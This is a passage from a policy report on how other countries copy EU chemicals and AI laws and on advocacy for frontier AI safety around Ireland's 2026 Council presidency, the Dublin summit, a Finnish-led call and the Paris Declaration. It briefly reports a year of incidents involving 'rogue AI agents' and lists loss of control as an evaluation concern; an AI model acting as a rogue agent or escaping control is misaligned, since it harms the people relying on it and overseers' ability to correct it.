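Other countries copy individual clauses less reliably than the overall model. The one-stop shop, which Italy and Latvia redesigned while chairing the Council, settles disputes among the regulators of different member states, so a single country has no use for it. Brazil's 2018 data protection law does require consent to be "unambiguous", the word that Ireland put in place of "explicit" in the GDPR draft during its 2013 presidency. The 1995 directive already contained the word, though, so Ireland at most kept it in the text available to Brazil's lawmakers.

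### Chemicals

South Korea passed its own version of REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, in 2013, two years after health officials traced a wave of deadly lung injuries to humidifier disinfectants. The scandal created demand for a law, and REACH provided a template. The Korean law also required companies to register chemicals and supply the data, but its scope was different. Companies had to register only the older substances that the government listed, initially 510. They had to register new substances at any volume, which was stricter than the EU's one-tonne threshold. An amendment in 2018 moved the law closer to REACH by covering all older substances above one tonne a year, with deadlines that run to 2030.

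Turkey, which has a customs union with the EU, copied REACH much more closely in 2017 but later postponed its registration deadlines. Britain copied REACH into its own law when it left the EU but lost access to the EU's database, so companies have to submit safety data again to a British regulator. The government has repeatedly delayed the deadlines for doing so. A country that copies the whole text still has to build the institutions and evidence it depends on.

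All these copies have a recognisable duty to register. Sweden's clearest gains in the wording of REACH were on substitution, which falls under the separate rules for authorising the most dangerous substances. Those clauses matter most where a country adopts the whole law, as Britain did.

### What other countries took from the AI Act

| Country | Similar to the AI Act | Changed or added | Status |
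|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Risk categories, transparency duties, extra duties for the most powerful models | No EU-style bans or mandatory outside audit; very low fines; support for industry | In force since January 2026 |
| Vietnam | Risk tiers, banned practices, transparency duties | Three tiers; companies classify their own systems; wide powers for ministries; subsidies | In force since March 2026 |
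| Brazil | Risk categories, including uses too dangerous to allow | Payment for copyrighted works used in training | Senate passed the bill in 2024; the lower house has not voted |
| Norway | The whole Act | Little, because it applies EU market law | In preparation |

South Korea's law has much smaller penalties than the EU's. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* puts the highest Korean fine at 30 million won, about €21,000, while the EU can fine companies up to 7% of worldwide turnover for the worst violations. For a company with a turnover of €1 billion, the EU's maximum is more than 3,000 times higher. The US International Trade Administration says the Korean ministry is deferring most fines for at least a year, except in cases of serious social harm.

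Eichen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes the Korean law as following both the EU's and one in the US state of Colorado. Its duties for frontier models are the closest parallel to the EU's. According to Schwab and colleagues, only the EU and Korea define which models they regulate by a measure of capability or allow an authority to designate particular models. But Korea's threshold is 10^26 operations, while the EU's is 10^25. The higher threshold appeared in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, and California used it in its 2025 law on frontier models. Spain also included it in the EU text of November 2023, four weeks after Biden's order, but negotiators later lowered it. The American threshold is therefore the one that spread, and the EU may have borrowed it for a while.

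This pattern fits the conclusion of *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) that the AI Act's influence abroad looks more like experimentalist governance than the Brussels effect. In experimentalist governance, jurisdictions try different rules and revise them based on one another's experience.

Vietnam's parliament passed its AI law on 10 December 2025. Le (2026), in *Vietnam's New AI Law Balances Innovation Push With Tight State Control*, reports that officials drafted it in three months. One of them said the law was safer than South Korea's and promoted development as Japan's did, so they had compared several models. An earlier draft was closer to the EU's law, with four risk tiers and fines based on revenue, according to Digital Watch's *Vietnam unveils draft AI law inspired by EU model*.

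MediaLaws' *Does Vietnam's AI Law signal a new model of AI governance* argues that Vietnam borrowed the AI Act's structure and terms without its institutions. Seventeen of the law's 35 articles leave details to later government decrees. The piece also suggests that Vietnam wanted such a law because it competes with Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand for investment and wants to look like a reliable partner under its trade agreement with the EU.

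Brazil's senators introduced their AI bill in May 2023, when the AI Act existed only in drafts. The OECD lists the AI Act among the bill's inspirations. Foreign lawmakers can therefore copy a draft, including Council presidency compromises that negotiators later dropped. Brazil went further than the EU on copyright. The Rio Times' *Brazil A.I. Copyright Law Could Deter Investment, Critics Warn* reports that the bill would make companies pay for works they use to train commercial systems.

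Brazil's lower house planned to vote on the AI bill on 27 May 2026 but missed that date and has not set another, according to TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026). In October the bill was still in the lower house, with 37 other proposals attached to it, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026).

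In the United States, Colorado adopted a law on "high-risk" AI systems in 2024 and then postponed it. Virginia's legislature passed a similar bill, but the governor vetoed it in 2025. As Schwab and colleagues note, California's law on frontier models attaches its duties to its own terms, such as "catastrophic risk". It does not reuse the EU's categories of harm. Canada's AI bill, which focused on risk as the EU's law does, lapsed when Parliament's session ended in January 2025.

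Few governments that use the same vocabulary for AI risks have adopted binding duties. In Schwab and colleagues' data, which end in July 2026, only 22% of the provisions are in binding law. Kenya, Chile, Brazil and Nigeria all have bills that would require developers to assess serious risks, but none has passed. Outside the EU, only South Korea has such a duty in force across the whole economy. The researchers based their categories partly on the AI Act, which favours the EU in the comparison, and they chose the countries deliberately instead of at random. Neither limitation explains why few of the many governments that describe the same risks require developers to address them.

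### Doubts in 2025 and 2026

CEPA found that few countries had copied the AI Act, which it attributed to the Act's complexity and the cost of checking systems before launch. Vietnam, which was not on CEPA's list, shows that a government can avoid both problems by adopting only the Act's outline.

Because the EU delayed its high-risk duties until December 2027, Vietnam's deadlines for existing AI systems now come first. Those systems have until March 2027 to comply, or September 2027 in health, education and finance, according to Baker McKenzie's *Vietnam Artificial Intelligence Law Foundation and Outlook* (2026). Governments that base their rules on results elsewhere will have none from the EU's high-risk duties until 2028 at the earliest.

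*Is Geopolitics Reversing the Brussels Effect* (2025), from the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, argues that influence may now run from other countries to the EU. It points out that the EU adopted a strategy to promote AI a few months after the United States and China announced theirs.

Mok notes that the US action plan of July 2025 promises to export American AI technology to countries that join its alliance, and that many governments now want their own AI models. Both the offer and the wish for domestic models make strict rules for developers less attractive. Schwab and colleagues summarise Anton Leicht's argument that technology rules with effects abroad once worked because they attracted little political attention, and that this is no longer true of AI.

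*Risk without borders*, from the Spanish think tank Elcano Royal Institute, checked the AI Act against nine malicious uses of AI and found that the Act covers only one extensively, state surveillance and oppression. It barely covers four others, including help with biological weapons. EU lawmakers left gaps on purpose because other EU laws already deal with fraud, cyberattacks and illegal content, but a country that copies the AI Act alone does not get those laws. The 2026 ban on sexual deepfakes has since filled one gap that Elcano identified. Because the ban is in the Act itself, countries that copy the Act can copy the ban too.

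Many governments that copy the text of AI rules cannot enforce them. CEPA reports that Peru has two AI laws and 17 bills but weak oversight. Guatemala would need to invest heavily in technology and staff to match EU rules. In Schwab and colleagues' sample, almost none of the bodies that evaluate AI have the power to act on what they find.

### Small states' laws that spread

For a small state, a clause in EU law has clear advantages over a national law. Companies must follow it throughout the EU, while a Cypriot law would apply only in Cyprus. Countries such as Norway adopt EU law in full, and candidates for membership have a strong reason to do the same. If Estonia's suggestion did lead to the "unless" construction in the high-risk rules, any government that adopts that article in full also adopts Estonia's idea.

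Governments that copy by choice usually take only the outline of a law. South Korea and Vietnam kept the idea of risk categories and wrote their own rules around it. A Council presidency mostly works on the details, which these governments replace, so its drafting should matter most through companies and through countries that adopt the whole law.

Some national laws have also spread without the EU's help. Sweden passed the first national privacy law in 1973, although the German state of Hesse had passed a privacy law in 1970. The idea of a general law with a specialised regulator spread across Europe and then beyond it, but Sweden's licence requirement for computer files of personal data did not spread as widely. Norway adopted a similar system in 1978, but the EU's 1995 directive relied mainly on notifying the regulator. Sweden replaced its own act in 1998 with a law that implemented the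 directive. Most countries copied the EU's version of the law rather than Sweden's.

Other Nordic inventions spread without an EU text. Sweden created an ombudsman, an official who investigates complaints against the state, in 1809. Finland followed in 1919 and Denmark in 1955. New Zealand modelled its own on Denmark's in 1962, and dozens of countries have since created similar offices. This took a century and a half, which is far too slow for rules on AI, a technology that changes every few months.

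Ireland's 2004 ban on smoking in workplaces, including pubs, spread quickly. Norway and New Zealand had similar bans in force within the year, and England followed in 2007. Ireland had about four million people and no market power, but other governments could soon see that pubs stayed open, customers obeyed and the air was cleaner. Shipan and Volden found the same learning mechanism among American cities.

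A national law that makes AI developers assess rare, severe risks cannot quickly be shown to work, because a year without a disaster proves very little. Evidence that a law against sexual deepfakes works could come sooner, because police and charities already count illegal images and would notice if one country's numbers fell.

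## Advocacy records: attempts to put frontier AI safety on a presidency's agenda

A small state cannot easily show by its own example that a law against rare, severe AI risks works, so campaigners concerned about those risks have asked small states to raise the subject with other governments during their turn as chair. Records of one such request, to Ireland, run from the first letter to the final event.

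### The request

In late 2025 the Irish government invited the public to suggest priorities for its Council presidency, starting in July 2026. On 12 December, the deadline, the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank that works on governing new technologies, submitted the form published in the Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Public Consultation on the Development of the Priorities and Policy Programme*. It asked Ireland to use its planned AI summit to "secure political commitment to prepare for the AGI-related risks and governance challenges" of the coming years. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

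The request took up one sentence, among eight suggestions that also covered biotechnology, consumer law and climate security. Most of the submission argued for "intergenerational fairness" as the presidency's guiding idea. The Centre did not say what the commitment should contain, which governments should make it or by when.

The form may explain why the Centre aimed at a summit rather than a law. The department wanted respondents to link their ideas to the EU's existing plans, such as the Commission's proposals for 2026. It also explained that a presidency's programme mostly covers work already under way in the Council. Preparation for AGI was not a Council file, but a host can choose the agenda of its own conference.

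Ireland had already chosen the subject of that conference. The ADAPT Centre (2025), an Irish AI research centre, reported strong support for a summit among participants in a national discussion and noted that the government had since announced one for October 2026. Its submission gave the title as "Enabling AI to Power Innovation-Led Growth in Europe". A later announcement, the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *Ireland’s International AI Summit will officially launch European AI Innovation Month*, shortened this to "Enabling AI to Power European Growth". The final theme was "Harnessing AI to Revolutionise Europe's Competitiveness", and neither change brought the wording closer to safety.

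### What appeared in Dublin

The Irish EU Council presidency's *International AI Summit* page lists three strands for 14 October: practical uses of AI, infrastructure, and "The AI Opportunity Ahead". None concerns AGI or severe risks. The *International AI Summit* site of Ireland's Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment adds "trustworthy AI governance as a competitiveness advantage" as a theme running through all three.

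Ireland's human rights commission made a separate request to the same host and got a similar result. Its letter of 17 April, *Human rights and equality considerations in the International AI Summit 2026 programme* (Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission, 2026), asked officials to include fundamental rights. The published strands do not mention them, and no civil society organisation was on the agenda, according to Carolan's *Europe’s AI Future and Security Challenges Take Center Stage at Dublin Summit* (2026). The commission is a state body with a conventional subject, so the main obstacle was probably the host's theme rather than the strangeness of AGI.

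Some speakers raised the risks anyway. According to The Irish Times' *Tech leaders outline AI dangers and opportunities at Dublin summit* (2026), a co-founder of Google DeepMind called recent incidents "early warning shots". Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said that hacking and "rogue AI" undermine trust. In an editorial that day, The Irish Times (2026) called the questions raised by faster AI "potentially existential". Ireland also set up a cabinet committee on the regulation and effects of AI, which the prime minister chairs (The Irish Times, *Taoiseach to chair new Cabinet AI committee*, 2026).

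The summit's formal product was the Dublin Declaration on Trustworthy, Safe and Sovereign Artificial Intelligence. It was described as a "shared vision" for AI across Europe (quoted in Carolan, 2026, *Riverdance Inside, Protestors Outside at Ireland’s Big AI Branding Bash*). It has six points of agreement, according to *Dublin declares AI is a good thing* (Kitson, 2026). The best-reported ones concern sovereignty, meaning European control over the technology Europe uses. *The Dublin Declaration says there's safety in independence* (Boran, 2026) reports that signatories promised to "reduce critical dependencies" and to help European organisations keep control of their data and AI capabilities. Boran also notes that the text never defines sovereignty, that Italy and Spain did not sign, and that the minister who signed for Ireland then introduced Microsoft's president as the keynote speaker.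 She does not report any promise about AGI.

The Centre wanted a commitment to prepare for one particular development, and the word "safe" in the title is not enough to meet that request. Governments use the word in nearly everything they say about AI, including the UN resolution whose first subject was "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems.

### The leaders' meeting

Advanced AI did reach a formal agenda in Dublin a month later. On 13 November the 27 heads of state and government met there for what António Costa, the European Council's president, described as their first dedicated discussion of AI. Carolan reports that one part of the agenda covered competitiveness and how Europe could become a "leading and sovereign player", while the other covered AI's risks, safety and security, and how Europe could contribute to international cooperation on governing advanced AI.

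Two outsiders, Arthur Mensch and Geoffrey Hinton, spoke to the leaders. Mensch runs Mistral, the French AI company that lobbied against binding duties on foundation models in 2023. Hinton, a Nobel laureate, left Google that year to speak more freely about AI's dangers. Euronews' *EU leaders discuss how to boost Europe's AI industry* (2026) confirms that both halves of the agenda came up. The leaders also had to discuss Ukraine after American envoys arrived in the city. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit*, expected competitiveness to come first.

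This half-day is the closest thing in Dublin to what the Centre wanted, but informal meetings produce no law, and Ireland did not decide the content. Costa called the discussion, wrote the invitation letter and set the agenda, while the Irish government hosted. This fits the finding by Bressanelli and colleagues that the rotating presidency does not seem to influence what the leaders discuss.

### Whether the request can take credit

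By Vandecasteele's test, the Centre had influence only if it reached its goal, and nobody has reported a commitment on AGI from the October summit. The November agenda covered the subject the Centre had raised, but Costa had other reasons to act. Stanciuc describes a year of incidents involving rogue AI agents, after which safety was "suddenly everyone's agenda item". The Centre may also have approached Costa's staff privately, which would leave no public trace. The public record does not show that the request influenced either meeting.

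The case is weak evidence of what a more determined campaign could do. The Centre sent one sentence to an Irish government that had already chosen its theme, and supplied no draft text for a declaration. Sweden, by contrast, spent years on chemicals and supplied officials and draft wording. Spain named its ban on sexual deepfakes a red line and wrote the clause.

### A stronger text from elsewhere

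Three weeks before its own summit, Ireland had signed something much closer to the request. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published on 21 September, carries the names of leaders or ministers from 20 countries and of the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen. The prime minister of Norway and the president of Finland head the list. Ireland's prime minister, Micheál Martin, is on it, and so are the leaders of Denmark, Estonia, Latvia, the Netherlands, Spain and Germany. They want:

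- companies to test models before release, on a mandatory basis, and to give independent evaluators enough access;
- governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give countries in every region access to trusted evaluation;
- UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds.

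Martin signed as a head of government, so he needed neither the Council's agreement nor its presidency. Holding the presidency may have made his signature more attractive to the organisers, but nothing in the text refers to it.

The countries that develop most frontier AI did not take part. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India as absent. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, had said that week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's G20 presidency, which follows the American one.

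Seven weeks later, some of the absent countries signed a different text, the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), dated 9 November. Its signatories were nine governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and Britain) and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. They agreed to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with attention to cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, and to publish the non-sensitive results in a shared format. Developers promised to be able to shut down models within their control, even during training.

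Wider membership required softer language. In September the leaders wanted mandatory testing before release, but in Paris the developers agreed to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Neither text is binding, and Ireland, Lithuania and Greece did not sign the Paris one.

### The dispute over small and middle powers

Many of the governments in these initiatives are "middle powers", a loose term for countries that have regional or diplomatic influence but are not part of the race between the United States and China. Some are also small states by this report's definition. People disagree about whether safety campaigners should spend effort on them.

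People who favour the effort usually point to several routes to influence. A few countries, such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, control chokepoints in the supply chain for advanced chips and could restrict sales. Others could pay for work that benefits everyone and nobody else funds, such as collecting AI incident data, auditing models or monitoring developers from outside. Governments can also work through the EU, the UN and the OECD, lobby Washington and Beijing directly, or offer neutral ground for talks between them. A national law can set conditions for selling AI in a market, in the hope of a Brussels effect.

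In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, rejects most of this. He argues that these routes assume outsiders can change how American and Chinese companies develop AI, which he thinks was always doubtful and is now untenable. In his view, a frontier developer could enlist the US government to get around a European rule that became a real burden, and a UN appeal achieves nothing on a subject where a major power refuses to cooperate.

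He attributes this to political attention. Mid-level officials used to negotiate such rules quietly, and compliance had become routine by the time politicians noticed. Now resistance comes sooner with every new law, and he writes that "the heyday of governing the US from outside its borders is over."

He also believes the effort does harm. American campaigners have to defend themselves against the charge that they want to import European regulation. In middle powers, campaigners who ask a government to use scarce leverage on a global mission lose its attention on other subjects. He accepts that ministers might listen to them on domestic concerns, such as defending the public against criminals who use AI, keeping income in countries whose workers lose jobs to foreign AI companies, and preventing wars that uneven access to AI could set off. But this work needs the same experts and money as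 the global effort, so it is hard to do both.

Leicht discusses a proposal that takes the opposite view to its conclusion. Two safety organisations, Conjecture and ControlAI, suggested that middle powers jointly threaten to sabotage critical digital infrastructure to win limits on AI development. He calls the paper honest about what real leverage would take but impossible to sell, because each country could gain by defecting. Ireland, for example, would be under enormous pressure to leave such a coalition first because it depends on tax from large American companies.

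The record of AI talks outside the EU supports Leicht's argument wherever a rule needs American consent. The United States got most of what it wanted on how the Council of Europe's treaty treats companies, despite having no vote, and it dropped South Africa's programme when it took over the G20 presidency. His argument is weaker within the EU.

A small member state can shape AI rules for 450 million people by changing a text that 27 governments and the Parliament adopt, without having to persuade Washington. Estonia probably did this with one word in the high-risk rules. Leicht thinks the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice works well as a tool, but he has doubts about its enforcement under American pressure. Governments postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties in 2026 but left the duties on the most powerful models in place. If the AI Office fined a leading American developer and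 the fine stood despite a threat of tariffs, his argument would be much weaker. If the Commission backed down, he would be largely right about Europe too.

The Paris Declaration is the other reason. Leicht seems to have written before it, since the latest UN campaign he covers is the 2025 call for "red lines" on AI. Three large American companies accepted commitments alongside a group of governments that did not include the United States, which is more than his argument would suggest. Still, the commitments are voluntary, and the companies may have promised little beyond what they were already doing.

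The two sides are also closer on specific measures than on strategy. The September call includes shared incident reports and access to trusted evaluators, and both would help a small country protect its own hospitals and banks, which is Leicht's priority. A campaigner could ask a small government for either measure without asking it to confront anyone.

Advocacy in Ireland partly tested Leicht's advice to start from a government's own interests. Alongside its one sentence on AGI, the Centre for Future Generations endorsed the government's chosen themes and asked it to advance a planned law on cloud computing and AI capacity. This approach did not win the commitment, though a single sentence is a limited test.

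### The calendar for Lithuania and Greece

Lithuania holds the presidency from January to June 2027 and Greece from July to December. Ireland's timetable is a rough guide to when each country's programme will close to new proposals. Ireland's consultation ended six and a half months before its term, and it planned to publish its programme in the month before the term began. Neither Lithuania nor Greece has to run a public consultation, so dates based on Ireland's timetable are estimates.

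| Step | Lithuania | Greece |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar of Council meetings due | June 2026 | December 2026 |
| Suggestions close, if it follows Ireland's timing | Mid-June 2026 | Mid-December 2026 |
| Programme for the term | December 2026 | June 2027 |
| 18-month programme shared with Ireland | June 2026 | June 2026 |

Lithuania's priorities are therefore nearly final, while Greece's are at about the stage Ireland's had reached when the Centre wrote. The shared programme already covers both terms, so a new request has to fit under an existing item or depend on events.

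The stage each law will have reached matters more than the presidency's programme. The Centre advised Ireland to let expert groups settle contested technical details in the trilogues on the Digital Omnibus, as they had in the code of practice. Ireland will chair none of those talks, because those on the AI part ended under Cyprus and those on the data part will not begin before Lithuania's term. The advice was reasonable, but it should have gone to Lithuania.

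| File | Lithuania, January–June 2027 | Greece, July–December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Data Omnibus, including AI training on personal data | Trilogues from about March | Final deal, if Lithuania does not reach one |
| Child abuse regulation | More trilogues if the round on 8 December 2026 fails; otherwise final approval | Pressure from the temporary rules, which end on 3 April 2028 |
| Digital Fairness Act, on consumer protection online | First reading by national experts, if the Commission proposes it on time | Possibly a general approach |
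| EU budget for 2028–2034, with money for AI data centres | Talks among governments | Last term before the budget period starts |
| High-risk duties in the AI Act | Preparation by the Commission and national authorities | Stand-alone systems must comply from 2 December |

The trilogues on the 2026 AI amendments took six weeks under a fixed deadline, and those on the GDPR took about six months. If talks on the data Omnibus begin in March, six weeks would bring a deal in April under Lithuania, while six months would bring one in September under Greece. The later date looks more likely because the file is broad and contested and has no deadline. If the statistical finding that chairs gain most at the final stage holds, Greece could have more influence over this law than Ireland or Lithuania.

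None of these files sets safety duties for the most powerful models. Those duties are already law, and the Commission can update the threshold that decides which models they cover. Unless the Commission proposes a new law, neither presidency in 2027 will have a frontier safety text to redraft. Governments could still support frontier safety through the budget by setting aside research money for evaluating AI.

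Even without a legal file, Lithuania and Greece could still sign the September call, which remains open. Neither had signed when Finland published it. Either could also propose Council conclusions, a non-binding statement like the one on chemicals that Sweden secured in 2001. Sweden's experience suggests that conclusions help most just before the Commission writes a proposal. The next session of the UN's Global Dialogue, in May, and Britain's G20 presidency fall in the same year as the two countries' presidencies.

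### Where to take a request

A presidency is worth an advocate's time when a law is already in the Council or in trilogue, the request fits within that law, and the advocate can supply wording that other governments could accept. It helps if the presiding government cares about the subject, which was the only condition Vandecasteele found necessary. A fixed deadline also helps, since governments then prefer an imperfect deal to none. Doubts about a chair's neutrality, such as those over Ireland and data law, matter mainly because they can make other governments suspicious of any text the chair writes.

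When those conditions are missing, someone else is usually the better target.

| Aim | Better target | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A new EU law | The Commission, years before the proposal | Sweden on chemicals |
| A clause that the current draft leaves out | A government that will insist on it, preferably with large allies | Spain, France and Germany on the deepfake ban |
| Stopping or delaying a text | A large state, since small ones rarely hold enough votes | Germany on the data Omnibus |
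| Technical wording in an open file | Any government that sends written comments | Estonia and Malta on the AI Act |
| A subject on the EU leaders' agenda | The European Council's president | Costa in November 2026 |
| A public statement by several governments | One or two governments willing to write it | The call headed by Norway and Finland |
| Better tests before a model's release | The developer, or the AI Office where EU law applies | The Paris Declaration and the code of practice |

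Small states appear in this table more often as ordinary members than as chairs. An advocate with a good clause and a supportive Estonian or Maltese ministry does not need to wait for that country's presidency, which comes once every 13 and a half years.

### Who led at each step

| Step | Dublin AI summit, October | EU leaders' meeting, November | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September |
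|---|---|---|---|
| Raising the issue | Ireland, on competitiveness | Costa | Apparently Norway and Finland |
| Setting the timetable | Ireland, with the Commission | Costa | The signatories |
| Drafting the text | Ireland as host, with the other signatories | No legal text | Not public |
| Deciding | Signatory governments, without Italy and Spain | No binding decision | Each government, by signing |
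| Carrying the rule abroad | Too early to tell | Nothing to carry | Governments and companies in the Paris Declaration, which refers to it |
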